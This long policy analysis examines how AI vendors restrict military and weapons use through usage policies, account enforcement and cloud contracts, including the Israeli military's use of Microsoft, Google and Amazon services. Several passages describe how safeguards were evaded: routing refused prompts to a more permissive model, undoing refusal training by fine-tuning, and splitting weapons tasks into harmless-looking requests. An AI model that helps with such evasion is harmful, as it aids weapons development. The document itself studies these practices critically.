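Terms of sale give the maker some control over how buyers use its robots. Boston Dynamics forbids buyers to use its robots as weapons or to harm or intimidate people. If a buyer does so, the maker can cancel the warranty, refuse repairs and updates, or sue. These penalties hurt a company that needs its robot serviced for years. They matter much less to an army with its own mechanics, and the contract does not bind someone who buys the robot second-hand. A maker that keeps a robot connected to its own servers could disable it, but many buyers, especially armies, would refuse such a connection.

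In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a four-legged robot firing a rifle during an exercise with Cambodian troops. Observers identified it as a Unitree model, and the company said it did not sell to the military. Both can be true, because Unitree sells its smaller robots to the public for a few thousand dollars or less and the army could have bought one through a dealer.

If Unitree's account is accurate, the company kept its promise not to arm its robots, but soldiers armed one anyway. Nobody outside Unitree can check its sales records. The footage did not show that the weapon was autonomous, since a soldier can aim and fire a rifle mounted on a robot by remote control.

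### How PAX ranked the promises

In August 2019, the Dutch peace group PAX published *Don't Be Evil?*, a report on 50 technology companies in 12 countries. PAX assessed whether they developed technology relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, worked on related military projects, and had committed not to contribute to such weapons. It questioned the companies and relied on public information about those that did not reply. PAX rated 7 companies as showing best practice, 22 as of medium concern and 21, including Amazon and Microsoft, as of high concern.

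PAX's ranking partly measured what companies were willing to say, because a published commitment improved a company's rating. A firm with no policy could score worse than one that made the same relevant technology and had written a good policy. PAX had little alternative, since military customers rarely disclose how they use a product. Google was among the seven companies with the best rating, largely because of the weapons pledge it has since dropped.

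## Acceptable use policies and their military exceptions, 2022 to 2026

An acceptable use policy binds a company's customers, unlike the promises PAX rated, which concern the company's own conduct. Customers agree to the policy by signing up. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, include it in the contract with each user. These policies matter most for language models, because the same model can write a recipe or a rocket's guidance software. Between 2022 and 2026 the main American vendors opened their models to armed forces, and some also wrote more detailed weapons bans for other customers.

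### From the written ban to the closed account

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 different prohibitions. Only seven developers explicitly banned weapons content: AI2, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Twenty-six banned misinformation in some form, which suggested to Klyman that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm. All 30 banned illegal content, but such a ban does little to restrict weapons work, because a licensed arms manufacturer can legally design weapons.

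A long list of banned uses is weak evidence that a developer is strict. Developers whose models anyone can download banned an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for developers who keep their models on their own servers. One of Klyman's explanations is that a developer gives up little by adopting a ban it cannot enforce.

The ban also has to reach people who never deal with the developer. App builders and cloud companies pass it on in their own terms. The data company Databricks, for example, publishes OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) for its customers. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that people who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud must follow the same Anthropic rules as direct customers. Enforcement is harder, because a cloud company that sells many developers' models has to enforce a different list of banned uses for each. Amazon's cloud sold Anthropic's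 models alongside those of six other developers, and Klyman found that Anthropic's policy matched each of theirs on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories. There was little evidence that cloud companies had built tools to enforce the different policies.

Unauthorised resellers are a bigger problem. In May 2026 Anthropic's software blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not sell Claude. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a service that keeps no record of what customers type. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The operator then set the platform to switch automatically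 to a more permissive model for each prompt that Claude would refuse. A weapons developer could use the same route.

Vendors find violations mostly with classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers for banned content. OpenAI once reviewed developers' applications individually. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and turned to monitoring instead, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026).

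Rare violations are hard to monitor for. Suppose that 100 of a vendor's million business accounts work on weapons, and that a classifier flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It flags 90 weapons accounts and about 1,000 others, so only about one flagged account in twelve belongs to a weapons developer, and the classifier misses ten weapons developers. Someone therefore has to review the flags. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page describes a combination of automated systems and human review, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also describes automated detection. But reviewers need conversations to read, and some business customers have contracts under which the vendor stores none.

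Developers also train the model to refuse requests that break the policy, but users have found many prompts that get around this training. Researchers have undone it by fine-tuning a model (training it further on new examples) through the vendor's own interface. Each refusal also covers only one request, so a customer can divide work on a weapon into tasks that each look harmless.

Finally, the vendor can act against the account. Google notifies the user and may restrict access after repeated violations. Anthropic can warn customers, slow or limit their service, or suspend or close their accounts. A banned customer who opens an account under another name regains access until the vendor notices.

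### Copies outside the vendor's reach

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer then cannot see users' requests or close their accounts, and users can remove the model's refusals. Only the licence still restricts them, and it may not be enforceable. It relies on copyright, and Klyman notes that nobody is sure whether copyright covers model weights. The developer may also be unable to sue someone who received the model from another user. Companies will probably comply anyway to avoid legal risk, but a foreign army has little reason to worry about an American copyright suit.

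AI companies also struggle to see how their models are used on classified networks. OpenAI accepts this in the national security principles published with *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), writing that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments. OpenAI (2026) told Amnesty International that, to compensate, it does not rely on contract terms alone. It plans technical guardrails that refuse or redirect prohibited requests, and its own staff will work alongside the military. In a statement about its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI also accused other AI companies of relying mainly on usage policies in national security work.

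Staff on site could see uses that a contract cannot prevent, but outsiders cannot verify that the staff are present or independent. Outsiders also cannot judge a military model by testing the public one. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) notes Anthropic's admission that its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, covers its general-access models, and that a model supplied to the military would not necessarily be trained on it. Claude's refusal to help a member of the public plan an air strike therefore does not show that a military version would refuse.

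### Four weapons clauses

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's policy both changed in November 2026. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* dates from 2024. Meta sets its rules in the licence for each version of Llama, its family of downloadable models. The table uses the Llama 4 licence, from April 2025.

| Vendor | Weapons | Watching people | Room for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans designing, making and testing weapons, the software and components that operate them, and arming drones | Bans tracking people without consent, live or from stored data | Can write different limits into contracts with selected governments |
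| OpenAI | Bans weapons development, procurement and use, including conventional weapons | Bans live remote biometric identification in public, and face databases built without consent | Must approve national security, police and intelligence uses in advance |
| Google | Does not mention weapons; bans content that facilitates violence | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | Can allow exceptions where public benefits outweigh harms |
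| Meta | Bans military and warfare uses, and weapons development | Bans collecting sensitive personal information without a legal right | Grants permission to chosen governments outside the licence |

A contractor that wanted a model to label vehicles in drone video for an analyst, as Project Maven's first software did, would face different rules at each company. Anthropic's ban on targeting software would probably exclude the work unless the contractor's government had a special contract. OpenAI would have to decide whether labelling counts as weapons use, and the contractor would need its approval either way. Meta's licence prohibits the work because it is military, whatever the software does. Google's policy has no clause that clearly applies unless the software also follows people.

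### Anthropic's revision of October 2026

Anthropic published its new policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. According to Cornelißen, the company described most of the changes as clarifications of what it already enforced, but the weapons clause became noticeably more specific. The previous version, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) preserves, covered systems designed to harm people, the delivery of those systems, explosives, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Under that wording, an engineer who wrote only the guidance code for a missile could have argued that code is not a weapon.

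A new clause in Anthropic's usage policy bans developing or operating software or components for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also covers ordinary hardware converted into weapons. A separate line forbids putting weapons on drones, vehicles or any other unmanned platform. According to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), which cites The Verge, Anthropic said it had found several attempts to use Claude for weapons guidance or control software.

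The surveillance section of Anthropic's policy bans tracking a person or their property without consent through location, biometrics, movements, online activity, communications or associations. The ban covers live monitoring, searches of old records, and building tools for such surveillance. Anthropic gives facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management" as examples. Customers also may not use Claude to decide or suggest whom the police should investigate, arrest or charge. The policy allows fraud checks if account holders have agreed to them, and it allows analysis of anonymised data.

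Anthropic added rules for customers who connect Claude to machinery that could injure someone, such as a vehicle, an industrial press or a surgical device. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic, and a controller independent of the model must limit things like speed and force. These requirements don't apply if a qualified person reviews Claude's commands before the machine carries them out. The rules are meant to prevent accidents, since the weapons clause already bans armed machines outright.

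Anthropic also lowered its threshold for acting against a customer. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the two texts and finds that the company used to act if it learned of a violation but can now act if it suspects one. The lower threshold suits weapons cases, where proof may come only after a test launch, but it also exposes innocent customers to more mistakes. The policy sets no standard for how strong a suspicion must be.

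Anthropic's policy gives limited assurance to customers who object to military work. It does not exclude any industry as such, so an arms manufacturer can use Claude for payroll or translation. Anthropic can also "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" in contracts with certain governments, if it judges the safeguards adequate. The policy does not name those governments or list any ban that always applies, so readers cannot tell whether the weapons clause binds a particular defence ministry.

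In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their technology on classified systems. Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the limits in those contracts.

### The rifle mount

In a viral video in January 2025, an engineer who posts as STS 3D showed a motorised rifle mount that aimed and fired on spoken orders. The engineer had connected it to an OpenAI service that lets software hold a conversation and trigger actions. When told of an attack from the front left and front right, the mount turned and fired in both directions, apparently with blanks. OpenAI told Futurism that it had identified a violation of its policies on its own and ordered the developer to stop before the site enquired.

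This counts as a deployment change because a specific use stopped, and anyone could watch the device and read OpenAI's answer. The change was small, since OpenAI's model turned speech into movements while a person chose the direction of fire. Other speech software, including free models, could do the same job, and the builder kept the mount. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI found the violation on its own, and the videos had already spread widely by the time Futurism asked.

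### Six weapons cases at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic reported six far more serious cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic version. It used Claude in place of human software engineers to write the code that steers and stabilises a flying vehicle. It ran several copies of Claude at once, one to write code, another to do research and a third to check the code. The group hid the purpose of the software and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why.

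A small freelance team in Russia set out to build a swarm of exploding drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. It trained its image recognition on Ukrainian combat footage and loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards. The team opened its accounts in late 2025 and early 2026, hid its location, and started the swarm project in mid-May. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance work. Screening the team at sign-up would not have revealed much, because its other work was genuine.

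One Chinese user built software to plan the jamming and suppression of air defences, and during the project changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another used Claude to write the specification for an anti-torpedo system and a proposal of more than 200 pages. In the other two cases, which involved no weapons code, a third Chinese user gathered public information on microwave weapons and their suppliers, and a Russian buyer had Claude draft orders that disguised where restricted goods were going. Anthropic said the buyer's activity was especially hard to detect because each request looked like routine office work.

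Anthropic says that banning every account it could link to the four development projects "shut down the whole operation" in each case, but the details it gives do not support so strong a claim. The Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, and the Chinese jamming project was also using a model on its own network. Losing Claude probably slowed the work, but the users kept whatever it had already written.

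Closing an account also does not disable surveillance software that already runs without Claude. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported that Anthropic had banned an account in June for using Claude to build a commercial surveillance platform. In another case, a consultant in Mali built a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reported that the finished system ran on local models, so closing the consultant's account did not affect it.

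Anthropic is the only source for nearly all of this, and it does not name the weapons users. Its account is more believable where it admits that some requests got through, because a company that wanted only to advertise its safeguards would have left those out. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish. Five of the six users were in China or Russia, where it does not offer Claude, so it lost no business it had wanted by banning them. The cases are therefore little evidence of how it would treat a large, lawful customer that drifted into weapons work.

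### The missing totals

Calculating a vendor's enforcement rate requires knowing how many customers break a rule and how many of them the vendor stops. Outsiders cannot count the violations, and vendors seldom publish useful figures on how many customers they stop. Klyman found in 2024 that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

Stanford CRFM's *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores AI companies on what they disclose. Its 100 indicators include the process for enforcing the acceptable use policy, how often the company enforces it, and the five largest government contracts for the model. The average score across 13 companies was 41 out of 100, down 17 points in a year. The index covers much more than enforcement, so the fall does not show that companies became more secretive about banned accounts in particular. Companies also became less willing to take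 part, as 30% of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

Anthropic has published one partial count, covering 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It described these as a subset of its bans in that period. It gave no such number for weapons, so six cases could be most of what the company found or a small part of it.

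### How the rules loosened for armed forces

Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, listing "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. On 10 January, the company removed "military and warfare". The new policy banned users from harming themselves or others, for example by developing or using weapons. In its changelog, OpenAI described the update as making the policy "clearer" and did not mention armed forces. The Intercept reported the deletion on 12 January.

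OpenAI gave two reasons for changing its ban on "military and warfare" use. TechPlugged reported that the company wanted broad principles that were easy to understand. OpenAI also said the old wording left some useful work in doubt. In EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes 'Military and Warfare' Usage Ban Wording*, a spokesperson cited its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. The ambiguity was real, but OpenAI could have resolved it with an exception for cyber defence and kept the rest of the ban. Its spokesperson declined to say whether the new wording still banned all military uses beyond weapons development.

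Lucy Suchman, who had co-written the academics' letter about Maven, argued that the change left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not build weapons in a narrow sense. IBTimes UK's *Why Is Tech Giant OpenAI Weakening Firm's Stance Against Business With Militaries?* quoted her as saying that contributing to warfighting platforms while denying any involvement in weapons "would be disingenuous". As she had predicted, OpenAI took on such work. In December 2024 it agreed to help the defence company Anduril improve systems that protect troops from drones, and said that this complied with its policies. A month later it cut off the engineer with the rifle mount. Both projects connected OpenAI's models to weapons, but the company had approved only the first.

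Anthropic left its general ban in place and made exceptions by contract. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) took effect on 6 June that year and applied to everyone who used its products. Later that month the company announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to fight human trafficking, expose covert influence campaigns or give early warning of military action, which could leave time for diplomacy. The bans on designing or using weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship and disinformation still applied to those agencies.

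In November 2024 Anthropic went further by joining Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies on a classified system. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, mocked Anthropic for making the deal while it warned about AI's risks to humanity. The deal also made it harder to maintain the distinction between intelligence and weapons that Anthropic had drawn in June, because analysts who find a military site and officers who choose targets may use the same software. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* cites a March 2026 NBC News report that called Claude a crucial component of Palantir's Maven program. Anthropic's rules forbid ordinary customers from using Claude for battlefield management.

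Meta changed its approach to military use after a breach of its rules became public. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could do little else because the researchers had their own copy of the model. It also argued that one outdated American model mattered little given China's spending on AI.

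Three days later Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir, could use Llama. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, argued that wide use of American open models would serve the country's security and economic interests, and that China and other countries were racing to set the standard instead. The timing suggests a response to the Reuters report, but Meta must have started planning earlier, because it named more than a dozen partners, some of which had already built products. In September 2025 it extended access to several allies in Europe and Asia.

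This left customers with a licence that still bans military use by anyone who downloads Llama, but Meta has exempted the armies that would obey the ban and cannot stop a determined army from breaking it. Critics also questioned whether the models were good enough for military use. Scale AI, one of the contractors, advertised a version called Defense Llama with an example in which it recommended bombs for destroying a building. Weapons experts told The Intercept that the advice was worthless.

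Google's rules for customers did not mention weapons, so its main public limit was its 2018 promise not to build them. On 4 February 2025 it deleted that promise from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead AI development amid global competition, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but it does not name any use that it would refuse.

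Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch called Google's removal of its named limits a concerning sign that an industry leader was abandoning red lines it had set for itself. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team, warned that the company would probably now work on technology that can kill people. Google's reasoning has some weight if a democracy's army would otherwise have worse tools than its rivals. But it supports working with such an army, not removing every named limit, because Google could have accepted military contracts and still ruled out weapons that attack without human approval.

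By 2026 the objections had widened from particular policies to military AI as a whole. Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 May to ask about the human rights risks of military use. According to Amnesty's *Global* (2026), OpenAI replied within a week, but Anthropic had not by the time of publication. In Amnesty's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), published on 16 June, a group of organisations and individuals called on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military kill chain.

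OpenAI took a different position in its principles three weeks later. It gives targeting-related uses heightened scrutiny but says they are "not categorically disallowed", and it declined to distinguish between offensive and defensive operations. It will not support weapons that work without "appropriate" human judgment, the Pentagon's word. People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the constraints, but they do not have to decide on each action. Like the Pentagon's directive, the rule could therefore permit a weapon that picks its own targets, if OpenAI judged the human control adequate. Since 20 November 2026 OpenAI has required customers to get its approval before any national security use, so it again reviews some uses in advance, as it did for all developers until 2022.

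## Microsoft, Google and Amazon as suppliers to the Israeli military, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. They beat Microsoft, which kept selling to Israel's defence ministry under separate contracts. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, employees, shareholders and rights groups pressed all three companies to stop these sales, but only Microsoft is known to have cut off any services.

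### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company rents out its machines, so it holds the customer's files in its own buildings and can suspend the account, unlike a company that sells a program for the customer's own computers. Because it bills by use, it also knows, for each subscription (the account through which a customer buys a set of services), how much data the customer stores, in which country, and how heavily the customer uses each AI service.

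Cloud companies say they do not read their customers' files. Hospitals and banks would be unlikely to store records with a company that did, and some customers encrypt their files with keys the provider does not hold.

A provider can still learn a lot from account records. In a hypothetical example, an army unit adds 300 terabytes of files a month and sends most of them through a transcription service and then an Arabic translation service. Without opening a file, the provider could tell that the unit is probably storing Arabic recordings in bulk, but not whether the speakers are commanders or shopkeepers, or whether a judge approved the recording.

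### Microsoft's answer in 2019

Microsoft had already stated its position on military customers in a dispute over its HoloLens headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view. In 2018 it won a $479 million contract to adapt the headset for American soldiers. In February 2019 a group of employees demanded that it cancel the contract, writing that they had not signed up to develop weapons. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told CNN that Microsoft was "not going to withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". The company kept the contract. Soldiers who tested the headset later complained of headaches and nausea, and Anduril took over the programme in 2025.

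Nadella was leaving it to voters to judge harm, since they can remove a government that misuses what it buys. That position is coherent for an American company supplying the American army, but it fits the Israeli case less well because Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank live under Israeli military power and cannot vote in Israel's elections.

### The May 2025 review

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that by March 2024 the Israeli military was using Microsoft and OpenAI models nearly 200 times as much as it had just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It also reported that the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted communications.

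In April 2025, employees interrupted a speech by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, and accused the company of harming civilians in Gaza. Neowin reported that Microsoft fired two of the protesters and that much of the dissent came from a staff group called No Azure for Apartheid. Combs (2025) noted in *Microsoft Gaza accusations* that the company published the results of a review only weeks after the interruption.

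In that 15 May statement, Microsoft (2025) said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It said it had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm, which, as Gizmodo pointed out, it did not name. It also acknowledged selling the ministry cloud and AI services, including translation, and giving emergency help to find hostages in the weeks after the attack, approving some requests for that help and refusing others. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported these admissions alongside the denial.

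Microsoft argued that armies normally use their own or a defence contractor's software for surveillance and operations, and that it had supplied the ministry with no such software. This is probably true of targeting systems, but it does not address the use the Associated Press had described, in which the military's own systems drew on material that Azure stored and translated.

Microsoft also said it could not see software running on the customer's own machines or the government cloud that other companies supplied. Few companies in this history have volunteered such limits. But "no evidence" is a weak finding from a review based on interviews and internal documents. These might turn up an employee who knew of a harmful use, but they would not reveal a use that the customer had kept to itself.

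### The stored phone calls

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Human Rights Watch's (2025) summary of the allegation, the unit stored and processed "vast quantities" of daily intercepts from Gaza and the West Bank. Sources told the reporters that officers had used the recordings when preparing air strikes.

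Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said its standard terms prohibited this kind of use. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reported the outcome in an email to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It had therefore disabled certain subscriptions, with their cloud storage and AI services, for one unit of the ministry. Smith did not name the unit or list the services.

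He began by writing that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decided what to sell. This fits awkwardly with Nadella's 2019 argument, which treated a customer's being elected as a reason not to withhold technology. By 2025 Microsoft was withholding some technology from the army of an elected government.

Microsoft kept most of its business with the ministry. Smith said the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and in June 2026 Microsoft confirmed that it still provided the ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI services, including translation.

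According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which reproduces part of The Guardian's report, Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August story. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither the military nor Amazon responded to The Guardian's request for comment. Microsoft announced the cut-off seven weeks after the story appeared, so the unit probably lost none of the recordings when it lost the use of Azure for this work.

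### Why the second review found what the first had missed

Covington reviewed Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's files. The new allegation was easier to investigate than the general question of whether Azure had harmed anyone in Gaza. The Guardian had named a unit, a type of data and a country, and with those details an investigator can find the relevant storage bills. Smith credited the newspaper, whose sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access".

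The calls were on Microsoft's own cloud in its own data centre, so the blind spots it had listed in May do not explain why it missed them. Its reliance on interviews may be part of the reason. The Guardian reported in August that executives feared some staff in Israel had concealed what they knew. In June 2026 Microsoft promised to re-examine how it manages security clearances that foreign governments issue to its employees. Someone with such a clearance may be legally unable to tell an employer what the customer is doing, so interviews may not get that information from the employees who know most.

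The second review was also narrower. It covered mass surveillance and did not establish whether the recordings had helped anyone choose targets. In its final report, Microsoft neither repeated nor withdrew its May claim about harm.

### Microsoft since the cut-off

Protests had continued through the summer of 2025, and by late September a dozen employees had lost their jobs or been arrested, according to The New Arab. The cut-off did not satisfy every objector. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported in July that a Microsoft technician in Italy had resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to use their power.

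On 7 May 2026 EFF, Amnesty International and other groups wrote to Microsoft asking it to publish the investigation's findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. Reports followed that the company had fired the general manager of its Israeli subsidiary. On 4 June Microsoft published its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which gives the findings in a few paragraphs and adds almost nothing to Smith's email. The Decoder noted that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data and that the summary left out the staff departures in Israel.

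The new part of Microsoft's announcement was a list of five changes. The company will strengthen its checks before signing national security contracts, re-examine clearances, and review its policies as circumstances change, for example when a war begins. It will also give staff more guidance and has opened a channel for reporting suspected misuse anonymously. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) led with the tighter controls on national security work. Checks before signing could matter most, since a company has the most freedom to refuse before it has a contract. But Microsoft did not name any use it would refuse as a result, or any outside body that would test whether the checks work.

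On 7 December 2026, rights groups filed a new complaint asking the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, see a doctor, pray or visit family. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the groups cite whistleblower records, which Amnesty's Security Lab reviewed, as evidence that Dutch servers handle the app's monitoring, security and log-in functions. Permit holders must use the app to confirm their return to the West Bank with a location-tagged selfie, and the groups think one of its modules is probably for face recognition. Microsoft's limits on selling that technology to American police would not apply to a foreign military.

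Microsoft said it does not monitor customers' workloads "for data protection reasons" but that every customer must follow its terms. The Israeli unit that runs the app said it complied with national privacy rules. Also on 7 December, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning about its remaining contracts, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). Shareholders were due to vote the next day on a proposal, backed by Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for a report on the risks of data centres in countries with human rights concerns.

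### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon are less free to do what Microsoft did. An October 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian drew on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the Nimbus contract. The contract bars the two companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their policies or those policies later change. A company that tried would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties.

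Under the contract, Israel may "make use of any service" so long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This is close to the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon later demanded, except that Israeli law determines what is lawful. In a memo written after the signing, officials noted that Google and Amazon had agreed to "subordinate" their terms of service to the contract. Their willingness to do so was reportedly part of the reason they beat Microsoft.

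The Israeli drafters had foreseen the situation that Microsoft faced in 2025. They worried that pressure from staff or shareholders, or a foreign court order, might make a company withdraw. They also planned for a court that demanded Israel's data and forbade the company to tell anyone. In that case, the company was to send Israel a payment matching the country's dialling code within 24 hours of handing over the data, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Google said any suggestion of illegal activity was false, and Amazon said it had no process for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Israel's Finance Ministry said the claim that it made companies break the law was baseless, but would not discuss the terms.

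Google has described Nimbus consistently in public. A spokesperson told Time that the work was "not directed at" secret or highly sensitive military computing for weapons or spy agencies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). That phrase describes the contract's purpose and does not rule out other uses by the customer. Israeli security sources told +972 that the army had made extensive use of Nimbus infrastructure. In May 2024 The Intercept reported that Israel's leading arms makers had to buy their cloud services from Google and Amazon, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This requirement makes weapons companies customers, but it does not prove that they use the cloud for weapons work, since they may use it only for tasks such as payroll.

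Google has also said that Israeli ministries agree to its terms of service and its acceptable use policy. The Intercept reported that an "adjusted" set of policies applied, and quoted a Google lawyer who warned before the award that the company would have to accept a "non negotiable contract". Google signed while its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance was still in effect. If the leaked terms are accurate, it agreed in advance not to enforce that pledge against this customer.

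Staff pressure has produced little visible change in the Nimbus contract. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins over the contract at its offices in New York and California. Investors have objected too, but Alphabet's founders hold a majority of its votes and can defeat any shareholder proposal. EFF wrote in *Google and Amazon* (2026) that Amazon had ignored its letters and that Google had repeatedly promised answers for more than a year without giving any of substance. In a November 2026 report, Breese credits Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, with helping to force the company to reverse its position on gagging former staff. The reversal made the contract easier to criticise but did not change it. ynet reported in October that a group of DeepMind employees had resigned over sales of AI for military use, calling the oversight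 inadequate.

### Amazon and the 3.5 million photographs

On 16 November 2026 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the military wanted to run Rekognition on them and had also used the software early in the war to look for hostages and suspected militants. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* added that soldiers had photographed displaced people passing through checkpoints, and that the military compared the pictures with its databases to flag suspects.

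Amazon answered that it had no "visibility" into the workloads customers run on its cloud. *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), citing the leaked documents, reports that the military had told Amazon in advance that the photographs were for face recognition. This makes Amazon's answer weaker than it would be for stored files, which a company can host without knowing what they are. Amazon's moratorium did not apply because it covers police departments and criminal investigations.

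If the 3.5 million photographs each showed a different person, one search of them all would return up to about four wrong people on average, even at the error rate in the laboratory test that Amazon cites. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Israeli face recognition in Gaza had wrongly flagged civilians as militants. That report concerned Corsight's software and the free consumer service Google Photos, so it is not evidence about Rekognition, but it does show that an army can use a vendor's product without a military contract.

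A staff group, Amazon Worker Intifada, responded with an internal petition and a public one asking Amazon to stop selling face recognition to Israel, according to Saunders (2026) in *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate*.

### Privacy, contracts and elected governments

The companies' best argument is privacy. If a cloud provider searched an army's files because of a newspaper's accusations, it could also search a newspaper's files at an army's request. But Microsoft found enough evidence to act without opening any files, so a company can promise not to read customers' content and still enforce its rules. The promise does make the company slower to notice violations, because it depends on others to tell it where to look.

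The clause against suspension can also be defended, because Nimbus serves civilian ministries as well as the military, and no government would want a foreign company to be able to switch off its health service because of bad press. But Microsoft cut off specified subscriptions of one unit and left the rest running, and a contract could allow that while still protecting civilian services.

Critics say a supplier should find out what an army is doing before selling to it, rather than wait for a leak. Michael Sfard, an Israeli human rights lawyer, told The Intercept that without serious vetting Google and Amazon "can be seen as complicit in Israeli crimes". Human Rights Watch called Microsoft's cut-off "an important first step". The critics' case is strong on surveillance, where Microsoft's own records supported part of the allegation. The evidence on targeting still comes mainly from military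 sources who spoke to reporters, and the companies could check it only by examining data they have promised not to open.

### The four tests

| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a named use stop? | Yes, one unit's use of specified storage and AI services | None known | None known |
| Did that last? | No reported reversal by June 2026 | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Did another vendor step in? | Reportedly Amazon | Does not arise | Reportedly the replacement for Microsoft |
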